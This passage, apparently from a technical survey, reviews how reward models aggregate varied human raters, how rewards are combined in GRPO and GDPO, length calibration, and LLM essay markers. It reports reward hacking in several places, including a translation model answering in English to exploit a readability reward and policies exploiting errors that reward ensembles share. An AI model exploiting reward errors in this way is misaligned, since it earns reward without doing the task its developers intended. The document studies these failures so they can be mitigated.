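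*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. The comparisons must connect all the items, and the raters must be connected through shared pairs, meaning pairs both raters have compared, whose items differ in reward. This is a linked design with shared pairs in place of shared items. Under these conditions, the choice probabilities determine everything except an additive constant in the rewards, a common scale and a common sign. The analyst can set the scale by convention, for example by giving the most trusted rater a slope of 1 or −1.

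The proof concerns probabilities, but a rater usually judges a pair only once, which gives very little information about a probability. So the analyst needs many shared pairs, or a reward model that connects different pairs through what the answers have in common. Hosseini and colleagues used a shared reward model in their experiments, where no two raters judged the same pair. They note that their theorem doesn't cover this case.

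The sign of the rewards matters more than their scale, because a system trained on reversed rewards would learn to do the opposite of what people want. Reversing all the rewards and all the slopes leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so only an assumption about the raters can settle which version is right, usually that most of them are reliable. Hosseini and colleagues tested how well this works with four simulated raters and 200 runs for each mixture.

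| Simulated raters | Correct sign when all rewards start at zero | Correct sign when rewards start at large random values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When all rewards start at zero and all raters are trusted equally at first, the majority of raters determines the direction of the first step, and later steps reinforce it. If the rewards start at large random values, those values can determine the direction before the raters have any influence.

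Majority rule is reasonable when the minority is making mistakes, but not when it has different preferences. In the earlier example, where 40 per cent of annotators prefer detailed answers, the slope model can fit the choices perfectly by giving those annotators slopes of −1. Their choices then count as evidence for brief answers, and the estimated gap rises from 0.31 to 2, as if everyone agreed. Real annotators in the minority on length would probably agree with the majority about accuracy, so they would more likely get low positive slopes than negative ones, which would still give their views less weight.

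### What the reliability models have achieved

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on tasks with known answers. In one dataset, 4,091 workers compared photographs and chose the older person. The Bradley-Terry model, which ignores differences between workers, put 79.01 per cent of pairs in the right order. Estimating each worker's slope raised this to 79.21 per cent. In a smaller dataset, where 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, estimating slopes raised accuracy from 68.04 to 69.59 per cent, and Crowd-BT reached 70.02 per cent.

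The gain on the photographs may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed questions with obvious answers. When Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers until they made up 44 per cent of the workers, the methods that estimate slopes remained the most accurate, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model became much worse. Estimating reliability therefore seems most useful when nobody has screened the raters. Neither task involves a difference of values, so the results don't show how the method would treat such a difference.

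Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, estimate a slope from a rater's characteristics instead of the rater's identity. They call this slope "rationality" and calculate it by adding coefficients for age, education, familiarity with language models and other characteristics. To separate the slope from the reward, they fix one coefficient at 1, which sets both the scale and the sign.

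They applied the model to PRISM by turning people's scores into 42,306 pairs, treating the higher-scored answer as the preferred one. Relative to the baseline groups, the coefficient was 0.283 for people aged 55 to 64, 0.203 for people somewhat familiar with language models and −0.079 for people unsure whether they had used one directly. Fluency in English had a coefficient of only 0.009. The confidence intervals are very narrow, for example 0.277 to 0.289 for people aged 55 to 64, but they assume independent observations. Several pairs can come from the same person's scores for the same prompt, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

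The evidence also doesn't show that these coefficients measure rationality. PRISM has no correct answers, and the reward comes from the same pooled choices. A group can have a low coefficient because its members are careless, have weak preferences or want something different from the rest.

Liu and colleagues also used their uncertainty estimates to choose among many answers to a prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound, instead of the highest estimated reward, improved the score from a separate reward model by 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Both rules used the same estimated rewards, so this gain comes from penalising uncertainty and doesn't show that modelling rationality improved the reward estimates.

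### Adjusting the weight of each choice

A reliable rater can still make a bad choice, so some methods estimate reliability for each comparison. The choices alone aren't enough to do this, because a model with a separate weight for every comparison could fit any choice as either genuine or reversed. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assumes that most comparisons are reliable and penalises departures from that assumption, so only choices that fit badly lose weight.

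*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) brings in outside information instead. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring, where an irrelevant first number influences an estimate. The slope for that comparison, which the paper writes as β, is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Because D describes the chosen answer, not the question, a rater who avoids the bias on a tricky question keeps full weight.

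The experiment used questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one. All the labels came from simulated annotators, who preferred the biased answer in a set proportion of cases. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table gives the share of correct answers on 2,900 test questions. Before this training, the language model answered 42.4 per cent correctly.

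| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β of 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β did no better in the three-to-one case, because any fixed β gives correct and biased labels equal weight. With three biased labels for each correct one, the best-fitting reward is higher for the correct answer only if β for the correct label is more than three times β for the biased labels.

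The improvement therefore depends on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55 per cent, the difference was at most one point. The researchers had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong and reverse its verdicts. Since they compared the method only with fixed and random values of β, it is unclear how much the simulated human labels contributed. Training directly on the judge's verdicts might have worked just as well.

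The paper acknowledges that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks paternalism, but defends the practice on the grounds that psychologists have shown these particular judgments to be less rational. That defence is plausible for errors in judging probability, but it would not apply to a preference for brief answers or a friendly tone.

### Stylistic biases in preference labels

When many raters prefer a certain style, estimating their reliability can make the combined scores worse, because a rater who ignores style disagrees with the majority and seems less reliable. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied how such tastes might pass from preference data into reward models. They looked at length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

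For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. It then rewrote the results to remove the feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided which version was better. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these judgments with the scores from four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset.

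The reward models preferred the list version in 89.5 per cent of pairs and the longer version in 60.1 per cent. They disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of pairs across all five features, and more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness. They agreed with people most often about lists, because people liked the lists too, so a strong preference isn't necessarily an error.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer had a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one had jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can amplify small imbalances in the training data.

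Part of this amplification comes from how preferences are counted. A reward model is counted as preferring whichever answer it scores higher, however small the difference. If it had learned that people choose the answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time, and two answers differed only in jargon, it would choose the one with jargon every time. A majority of three people with the same slight preference would choose it only 57 per cent of the time. This can't explain why people and models often disagreed about which version was better, but it means the models' percentages exaggerate the strength of their preferences.

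Bharadwaj and colleagues also added training pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature and the preferred one did not. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, mainly because it fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery, where the models had not initially been more biased than people. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

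Training data can therefore strengthen or weaken these preferences, although the experiment doesn't prove that imbalances in the original labels caused them. The results also show the danger of correcting for a feature without first checking whether people value it. Developers can instead correct a reward model for length after training it, which the next section discusses.

### Losing the absolute level

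Because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, comparisons can't show that both answers are bad. Two excellent answers with rewards of 5 and 4 produce the same choices as two terrible ones with rewards of −5 and −6. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends testing a reward model on new comparisons and on the behaviour it produces, instead of treating its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

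One remedy, used in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025), is to let annotators reject both answers. An answer's reward is then the log-odds that annotators choose it over rejecting both, so a reward of zero marks the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

But raters may draw that boundary in different places. Suppose an answer has a reward of 0.5 for an average rater. A rater who is one point stricter accepts it 38 per cent of the time, and one who is a point more lenient accepts it 82 per cent. The offset no longer cancels, because it applies to the answer but not to the option of rejecting it. Developers who want to know whether answers are good enough must therefore account for severity again, as examiners do when they set a pass mark.

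## Several reward models combined in one training run

Developers often train a language model on several rewards at once, such as helpfulness, accuracy and brevity. Each reward comes from a reward model or an automatic check, and the training algorithm combines the scores for each answer. The reward models act as raters that each score every answer, a complete design that examiners and reviewers almost never have. But a reward model's offset can differ from prompt to prompt, and whether that matters depends on how the developers combine the scores.

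### An unknown constant for each prompt

Bradley-Terry training only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose a second reward model gives the same rewards as the first plus a number c(x) that depends only on the prompt x. This number cancels in every comparison, just as a rater's offset does, so both models fit the training data equally well. Each prompt therefore has its own arbitrary constant, like an unconnected group of items on a panel, whereas the first section had a single arbitrary zero point. For example, the two models could differ by 3 points on a cooking question and by −2 on a legal one.

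Suppose one reward model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 2.0, and another scores A at 1.5 and B at 1.2. The table shows four ways of combining the scores, before and after adding 5 to both of the first model's scores.

| Rule | A, B before | Preferred | A, B after | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.5, 3.2 | B | 7.5, 8.2 | B |
| Sum minus the average sum for the prompt | −0.35, 0.35 | B | −0.35, 0.35 | B |
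| Minimum | 1.0, 1.2 | B | 1.5, 1.2 | A |
| Average minus the variance between models | 1.19, 1.44 | B | −1.31, −4.31 | A |

In a sum, weighted or unweighted, the constant raises both answers' rewards equally. Many training algorithms also subtract a group baseline, the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, which removes the constant.

Suppose developers take the minimum of the two models' rewards. If the first model's rewards are all raised by 5 points, they are never the lowest, so the second model alone determines which answer wins. Some developers instead subtract the variance to penalise answers on which the models disagree, but the variance also includes the arbitrary gap between the models' average rewards.

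Subtracting each model's average for the prompt before taking the minimum solves the problem. The first model's rewards become −0.5 and 0.5 and the second's become 0.15 and −0.15, so the minima are −0.5 for A and −0.15 for B. Adding a constant to either model's rewards no longer changes these minima. Subtracting averages harmed conference scores because reviewers had read different papers, but here both models have scored the same answers, so it removes no real difference between them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) instead adds a small penalty during training that pulls the rewards for each prompt towards an average of zero.

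### Standardising rewards before adding them up

A sum is still sensitive to scale. A reward model's scale partly reflects how consistent the choices in its training data were, and an automatic check has whatever scale its designer picked. Neither scale reflects how much the developers care about the quality being scored.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the *advantage*, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer. Developers with several rewards usually add them up and then calculate the advantage from the total.

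*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that when rewards are summed, the one with the largest spread dominates. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For two such rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1, and the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

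They saw the consequences when they trained a Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by answering in English. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability, although it was not a translation.

To correct this, Ichihara and colleagues standardise each reward within the group before adding the rewards up. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does the same, then standardises the sums across the whole training batch so that the advantages don't grow as developers add more rewards. The next table compares standardising before adding with standardising after adding for three answers, leaving out the batch step.

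| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Second reward | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Add, then standardise (GRPO) | −1.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| Standardise, then add (GDPO) | −0.31 | 0.46 | −0.15 |

GRPO favours C, the best answer by the first reward, and the second reward has almost no effect. GDPO favours B, which is average by the first reward and nearly the best by the second. Adding 5 to the first reward would change neither result, but multiplying it by 10 would increase its influence under GRPO and make no difference under GDPO. The group baseline already removes the offset, so standardising corrects the difference in slope.

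Developers who want unequal weights under GDPO must therefore apply them after standardising. A weight on the raw reward would cancel.

Liu and colleagues present GDPO mainly as a way to preserve information. Suppose two answers face two pass/fail checks, and the first answer fails both. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one check or both, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second passes both. More generally, *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, points out that summing the rewards before standardising gives the same advantage to any two answers with the same total, while standardising each reward first usually doesn't.

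One of Liu and colleagues' examples doesn't work, however. Three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. They say GDPO's advantages would not all be zero, but the standardised rewards are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first check and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, so each answer's total is also zero.

More distinctions between answers aren't always better. If a point on one reward matters as much to the developers as a point on the other, two answers with the same total are equally good, and training should treat them alike. Standardising helps only when the units are arbitrary, as they often are with reward models.

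### What GDPO achieved

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In tool calling, a language model chooses a software function and fills in its inputs, and there was one reward for correctness and one for format. In mathematics, the rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives some of the results, including those for AIME, a mathematics competition.

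| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
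| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

On AIME, GDPO and GRPO both made answers much shorter, but GDPO lost less accuracy. Across three models and five mathematics tests, GDPO produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one, so the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" GRPO is a little too strong. In coding with two rewards, GDPO solved 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more of the test cases. With a third reward for avoiding crashes, the two methods solved about the same share, but GDPO's programs crashed less often.

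Liu and colleagues also tried subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. After this training, none of the 1.5B model's tool-calling answers had the required format. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Dividing probably helped GRPO because it magnified differences in format whenever all the answers to a prompt were equally correct.

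Other researchers have found smaller or less certain benefits. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained four sizes of a coding model on seven rewards. Average scores with GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 points for the three smaller models, and GDPO was 1.6 points better for the largest.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, trained models without human labels, using one reward for agreement between sampled answers and another for the model's confidence. When they summed the rewards before standardising, accuracy fell and the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on training as the agreement reward. Standardising each reward separately removed that imbalance, but training still broke down after about 240 steps unless they added another safeguard.

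Most of these rewards are automatic checks or statistics of the model's own output. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) test combining reward models more directly in *Arena-T2I Hard*. They trained image generators on PickScore, a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to about 500,000 choices between images, and on a checklist of whether each image contains what the prompt specifies. The table shows how much each reward changed when they trained the generator FLUX.1-dev.

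| Training reward | Change in PickScore | Change in checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore alone | not given | −1.1% |
| Checklist alone | −2.5% | +6.8% |
| Both, with GDPO | +3.5% | +10.5% |

Standardising doesn't guarantee progress on both rewards when they conflict. Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that tends to favour long answers with a reward for matching a reference length. Training a Qwen model with separately standardised rewards changed its reward model score from 5.55 to 5.51 and its length score from 0.42 to 0.44. GRPO raised the reward model score to 5.81 but lowered the length score to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues consider staying close to the starting scores the right outcome when both rewards matter, but a developer would have paid for a training run that changed very little.

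Their other results suggest that putting each reward on a sensible scale matters more than recalculating that scale for each group. In a translation task, they estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once from older data and kept them fixed. This also prevented the model from exploiting the readability reward, though they warn that fixed values can make learning unstable when the type of text changes.

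Repairing a faulty reward can help even more than standardising each reward separately. In translation into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of a Llama model's outputs were not in Chinese after GRPO, compared with 5.6 per cent when the rewards were standardised separately. When Ichihara and colleagues penalised other languages directly, the figures fell to 1.2 and 0.6 per cent respectively.

### Magnified noise and lost priorities

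The standard deviation of a reward within a group reflects both the reward's scale and how much the answers really differ. Dividing by it removes both. Suppose a reward model's scores contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the true rewards of the answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, noise accounts for 1 per cent of the variance in the scores. If the true rewards for another prompt are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of 0.05, noise accounts for 80 per cent. After standardising, the rewards for both prompts have the same spread, so they influence training equally.

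*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single reward. The lower bound on the error in each prompt's training signal is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so the bound rises as the variance falls. With GDPO, this problem applies to each reward separately.

Summing rewards before normalizing them can also magnify noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that opposed rewards can cancel, leaving totals that are almost equal. If three answers score 0, 5 and 10 on one reward and 10.1, 5 and 0 on another, the totals are 10.1, 10 and 10, and GRPO turns the difference of 0.1 into advantages of 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58.

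The same paper relies on a small constant in GDPO's denominator to keep the normalized reward stable when the original reward hardly varies. The constant helps only when the reward's standard deviation is about as small as the constant. A constant of 0.0001 halves the normalized reward if the standard deviation is also 0.0001, but reduces it by only 1 per cent if the standard deviation is 0.01.

Standardising can cause problems even without noise. Suppose a language model writes 16 answers, of which eight are correct and 15 have the right format. The one badly formatted answer is among the correct ones.

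| Answer | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, good format | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| Correct, bad format | −0.85 | −2.78 |
| Wrong, good format | −0.85 | −0.72 |

Only one answer is badly formatted, so the format rewards hardly vary and GDPO gives that answer a standardised format reward of −3.75. Training then discourages this correct but badly formatted answer almost four times as strongly as a wrong one. That might suit a developer whose software can't read badly formatted answers, but not one who cares mainly about correctness.

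*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book based on its author's training logs, warns that standardising every reward in this way weakens the signal for correctness. None of its four runs with such methods beat a simpler baseline, but this evidence is weak because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory. The book recommends giving secondary rewards only to correct answers, which is known as gating.

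Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Reducing the weight on brevity to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often answers were too long. With GDPO, giving the brevity reward only to correct answers raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the untrained model's 55.4 per cent, but also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. GRPO with the same gate reached 53.3 per cent accuracy, so gating and standardising worked better together than either did alone. *ABot-OCR Technical Report* (Jiang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) also combines the two methods, rewarding a document transcription system for the structure of tables and formulas only if the text is accurate enough.

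A gate compares a score with a threshold, so the score's absolute level must be meaningful. A check in which 1 means correct meets this requirement. But a Bradley-Terry reward model's scores include a different unknown constant for each prompt, so the same threshold could be strict for one prompt and lenient for another.

Another method, from Hu and colleagues, keeps the raw total but divides it by a number based on the correlations between rewards, which don't depend on scale. Models trained this way had higher average coding scores than those trained with GRPO or GDPO at all four model sizes. The largest solved about 55 of 228 programming problems (24.1 per cent), compared with about 37 for GDPO. But a reward with a wide range of scores can still determine which answers in a group do best. In the three-answer example, the method would still favour C and would change only how much influence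 that prompt has on training.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, which keeps only the order of the answers within a group, just as one can correct for differences between reviewers by keeping only their rankings. GOPO treats a tiny difference in reward like a large one, so noise in a nearly constant reward remains a problem. For example, rewards of 0.499, 0.500 and 0.501 could become −1, 0 and 1.

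*SAW* (2026) instead adjusts the weights during training, because rewards stop improving at different times. In a tool-calling run with GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing.

### Errors that all reward models share

Earlier work combined reward models that were all meant to measure the same thing. Such a set is called an ensemble, and its members often differ only in the random choices made during training. Researchers hoped that ensembles would prevent *reward hacking*, in which a language model earns higher rewards by exploiting a reward model's errors instead of writing better answers.

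Coste and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles in a simulation where a larger reward model stood in for human judges. Using the lowest score from any member, or subtracting the variance between members' scores from their mean, greatly reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members were pretrained separately. But their ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

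Neither averaging nor taking the minimum can remove such an error. Suppose reward model k gives an answer the reward

quality + shared bias + individual error of model k

Averaging five reward models reduces the standard deviation of their independent errors by more than half but doesn't change any bias they share. Taking the minimum uses the score with the most negative individual error, and also keeps the shared bias. If all five models give an extra point for a list, both rules give the extra point. Penalising disagreement doesn't help either, because the models agree about the list. As training continues, the language model can still earn reward from the shared error after the ensemble has removed most of the other errors.

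Reward models often share errors because many are trained on similar data. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested ten leading reward models and found a strong bias towards long answers in eight, so an ensemble of those eight would also have it.

Adding a different kind of reward can help more than adding another of the same kind. Ban and colleagues report in *Arena-T2I Hard* that PickScore and the checklist together gave a better balance between attractiveness and accuracy than an ensemble of four Bradley-Terry rewards. The checklist also has errors, since a model answers its questions, but they may differ from the errors of models trained on people's votes.

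Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. When they trained an image generator on a preference model alone, the reward kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then fell. They therefore added checks for known tricks, such as unrequested garbled text. Failing a check removes any positive preference reward, but passing adds nothing, so the generator can't earn reward just by satisfying the checks.

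In blind comparisons by users, this training raised the rating of FLUX.2-dev by 69 points. Ideogram-4 gained about 20 points, only slightly more than the combined margins of error. The recipe combines standardised rewards with gates, a preference model trained on about 5 million votes, and an average of several trained generators, so the ratings can't show how much standardising contributed.

The undetermined constants may also interfere with this penalty. Ban and colleagues standardise the preference reward over the current batch and remove it only when it is above the batch average. If a batch contains several prompts, one prompt's images may all fall below that average merely because the reward model's constant for that prompt is low, and the checks would then have no effect on those images. Subtracting each prompt's own average first would avoid this.

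### Correcting for the length of an answer

A bias towards long answers is an offset that depends on the answer. Averaging reward models with the same bias won't remove it, but developers can measure an answer's length and try to correct for it. Huang and colleagues assume that

reward = calibrated reward + bias at that length

The estimated bias is the average reward of other answers of similar length. Suppose one answer has 2,000 characters and a reward of 3.0, and another has 1,000 characters and a reward of 2.5. If rewards average 1.8 for answers of about 2,000 characters and 0.9 for those of about 1,000, subtracting these averages gives calibrated rewards of 1.2 and 1.6, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

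A simple average requires the analyst to decide how close in length the other answers must be. Huang and colleagues' main version instead fits a straight line around each length, giving more weight to answers closer to that length, then refits the line with less weight on answers whose rewards are far from it. The calculation needs no new human labels or further training of the reward model, and it took 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on a single processor.

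They tested 33 reward models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which the better answer is known. Calibration reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. The accuracy score rose by an average of 3.11 points in the best version, which also subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character. Without the penalty, the average gain was 2.68 to 2.96 points, depending on how wide a range of lengths each fit used. Five of the 33 models became worse, by about one point at most.

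The extra gain from the penalty is puzzling. A penalty proportional to length changes the rewards and the fitted line by the same amount, so subtracting the line should cancel it. If Huang and colleagues fitted the line to the rewards without the penalty, the penalty would have remained and further favoured short answers.

On RewardBench, choosing the shorter answer in every pair is right 60 per cent of the time, which contradicts the method's main assumption that true quality doesn't vary with length. Huang and colleagues multiplied the correction by different constants and got the best results at 1.4 times the estimated bias. Some of the improvement on RewardBench may therefore arise because the shorter answer is more often correct there, so developers can't assume the same gain on other prompts.

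The assumption can also fail in the other direction. Suppose people ask for detailed explanations, and true quality rises by 0.3 points for every 1,000 characters. A biased reward model adds another 0.5 points, so the average reward rises by 0.8 points for every 1,000 characters. Calibration removes all 0.8 points, so a reward that overvalued 1,000 extra characters by 0.5 points now undervalues them by 0.3. Calibration therefore helps only when the bias is larger than the real relation between length and quality. Subtracting a reviewer's mean has the same weakness.

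The unknown constants also affect the estimate, because the average at each length mixes answers to different prompts. If a reward model's constants are higher for prompts that need long answers, the method counts the difference as length bias. Comparing rewards and lengths only between answers to the same prompt would avoid the problem. When Huang and colleagues calibrate GPT-4 as a judge of pairs, they do this by predicting the difference in reward from the difference in length.

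They also used calibrated rewards to choose training pairs for two language models, with two reward models for each. Compared with training on the original rewards, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a measure of answer quality that adjusts for length, by 6.8 to 9.6 percentage points across the four combinations. One Llama model's average answer shrank from 2,404 characters to 1,867. These results are more relevant to training than the RewardBench scores, although the win rate also assumes that length deserves no credit of its own.

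A fixed penalty per character also helped, but its effect depends on the reward model's scale. A penalty of 0.001 points per character can outweigh the score differences in a reward model whose scores lie close together and have almost no effect on one with a wide range. Estimating the length bias from the model's own rewards adjusts for this scale. The method also worked for formatting, where calibrating for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases raised RewardBench scores by an average of nearly 1.9 points.

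### Reward models that overrate certain language models

A reward model's offset can also depend on which language model wrote the answer. *CHARM* (2025) addresses reward models that score some language models' answers higher than people's preferences justify. It uses Chatbot Arena as its reference, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to calculate an Elo rating for each language model, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other.

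If one language model is rated 100 points above another, people should prefer its answers about 64 per cent of the time. Suppose a reward model's scores instead imply an 80 per cent chance on every prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 80 per cent corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39 and 64 per cent to a gap of 0.58, so subtracting 0.81 from the first model's rewards would make the scores match the ratings. CHARM uses the ratings in a similar way to adjust scores and build corrected training data for the reward model.

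The ratings serve as anchor items, so they can show that all the reward models share an error, but not where it occurs. If a reward model overrates a language model only on coding questions, subtracting the same amount from every score would leave part of the error in the coding scores and add a new error to the others.

The correction also carries over the voters' errors. The image generator recraft-v4 ranked 29th on an Arena leaderboard but fourth of 11 in *Arena-T2I Hard*, where Ban and colleagues measured how accurately images followed their prompts. Matching a reward model to that leaderboard would have lowered recraft-v4's scores despite its accuracy.

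## Language models used as essay markers

Educational software increasingly uses language models to mark students' writing. An analyst can have every model mark every essay several times, so the models' offsets are much easier to measure than those of clinical examiners or conference reviewers. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) did this with 12 models from four companies and 2,377 essays, which took 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460.

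The main set contains 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 essays are in English and come from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people marked each essay. Each model marked every essay at least three times, except that one model became unavailable before the English marking began.

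The audit is an independent researcher's preprint. Sunkavalli wrote down the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, but uploaded them to a public archive only afterwards, so the evidence that they came first is from his own records. He added the tests of remedies later and describes them as exploratory.

### Similar correlations, very different marks

On the 1,000-point ENEM scale, the most lenient model, Llama 3.3, marked 30 points above the human scores on average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked 189 points below them, a gap of 219 points. Yet every model's marks correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing by correlation would have seen little difference between the models.

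A correlation can't reveal an offset because the first step in calculating it is to subtract each marker's mean from that marker's scores. Suppose a person gives three essays 500, 600 and 700 points. A model with an offset of +30 gives them 530, 630 and 730, and a model with an offset of −189 gives them 311, 411 and 511. Subtracting the means leaves all three markers with scores of −100, 0 and 100, so both models correlate perfectly with the person. With a pass mark of 600, the first model passes two essays and the second passes none.

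On the English essays, the two trained people differed by at most 1 per cent of the scale on average, while the most and least severe models differed by 15 to 33 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the contrast because it sets the extremes of 11 models against a single pair of people. But the standard deviation of the models' severity was also 8 to 15 times the standard deviation implied by the difference between the two people.

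The models also tended to mark too low. Their average offset on ENEM was −88 points, and on the English essays all 11 models were more severe than the trained human raters in all four sets. Comparing the models only with one another would not reveal this shared offset.

The 88 points are an error only if the human marks are accurate, and those marks are a weak standard for ENEM. They come from websites where students submit practice essays, and the dataset has one set of marks per essay and doesn't identify the markers. If the markers were generous, the models would seem too severe. The 219-point gap between models doesn't depend on the human marks, because all the models marked the same essays.

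### How many anchor essays a correction needs

Sunkavalli corrected each model's offset by comparing its marks with the human marks on a few anchor essays and subtracting the average difference, then tested the correction on 400 other essays. The table gives the root mean squared error, averaged over the 12 models.

| Correction | Anchor essays | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Subtract the offset | 10 | 167 |
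| Subtract the offset | 30 | 162 |
| Subtract the offset | 100 | 160 |
| Fit a straight line | 100 | 154 |
| Match the distribution of human marks | 100 | 178 |

The benefit levels off because most of the error would remain even if the offset were known exactly. A model's mark for one essay would still typically differ from the human mark by about 160 points. Estimating the offset from n anchors adds a variance of 160²/n, so the total error is about 160 × √(1 + 1/n). This formula gives 168, 163 and 161 points for 10, 30 and 100 anchors, within a point of the observed figures.

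The error in the offset itself falls more slowly, from about 51 points with 10 anchors to 29 with 30 and 16 with 100. With only 10 anchors, fully correcting a model such as Nova 2 Lite, whose offset was 23 points, would therefore usually make its scores less accurate. Sunkavalli recommends 30 to 100 anchors. With fewer, shrinkage would reduce the risk.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which essays are better. The human marks had a standard deviation of about 180 points, and the models' average correlation with them was 0.515, so the best straight-line correction leaves an error of 180 × √(1 − 0.515²) = 154 points. The fitted lines had already reached this limit, so more anchors would not improve them. Some of this error comes from errors in the human marks, which no correction of the models can remove.

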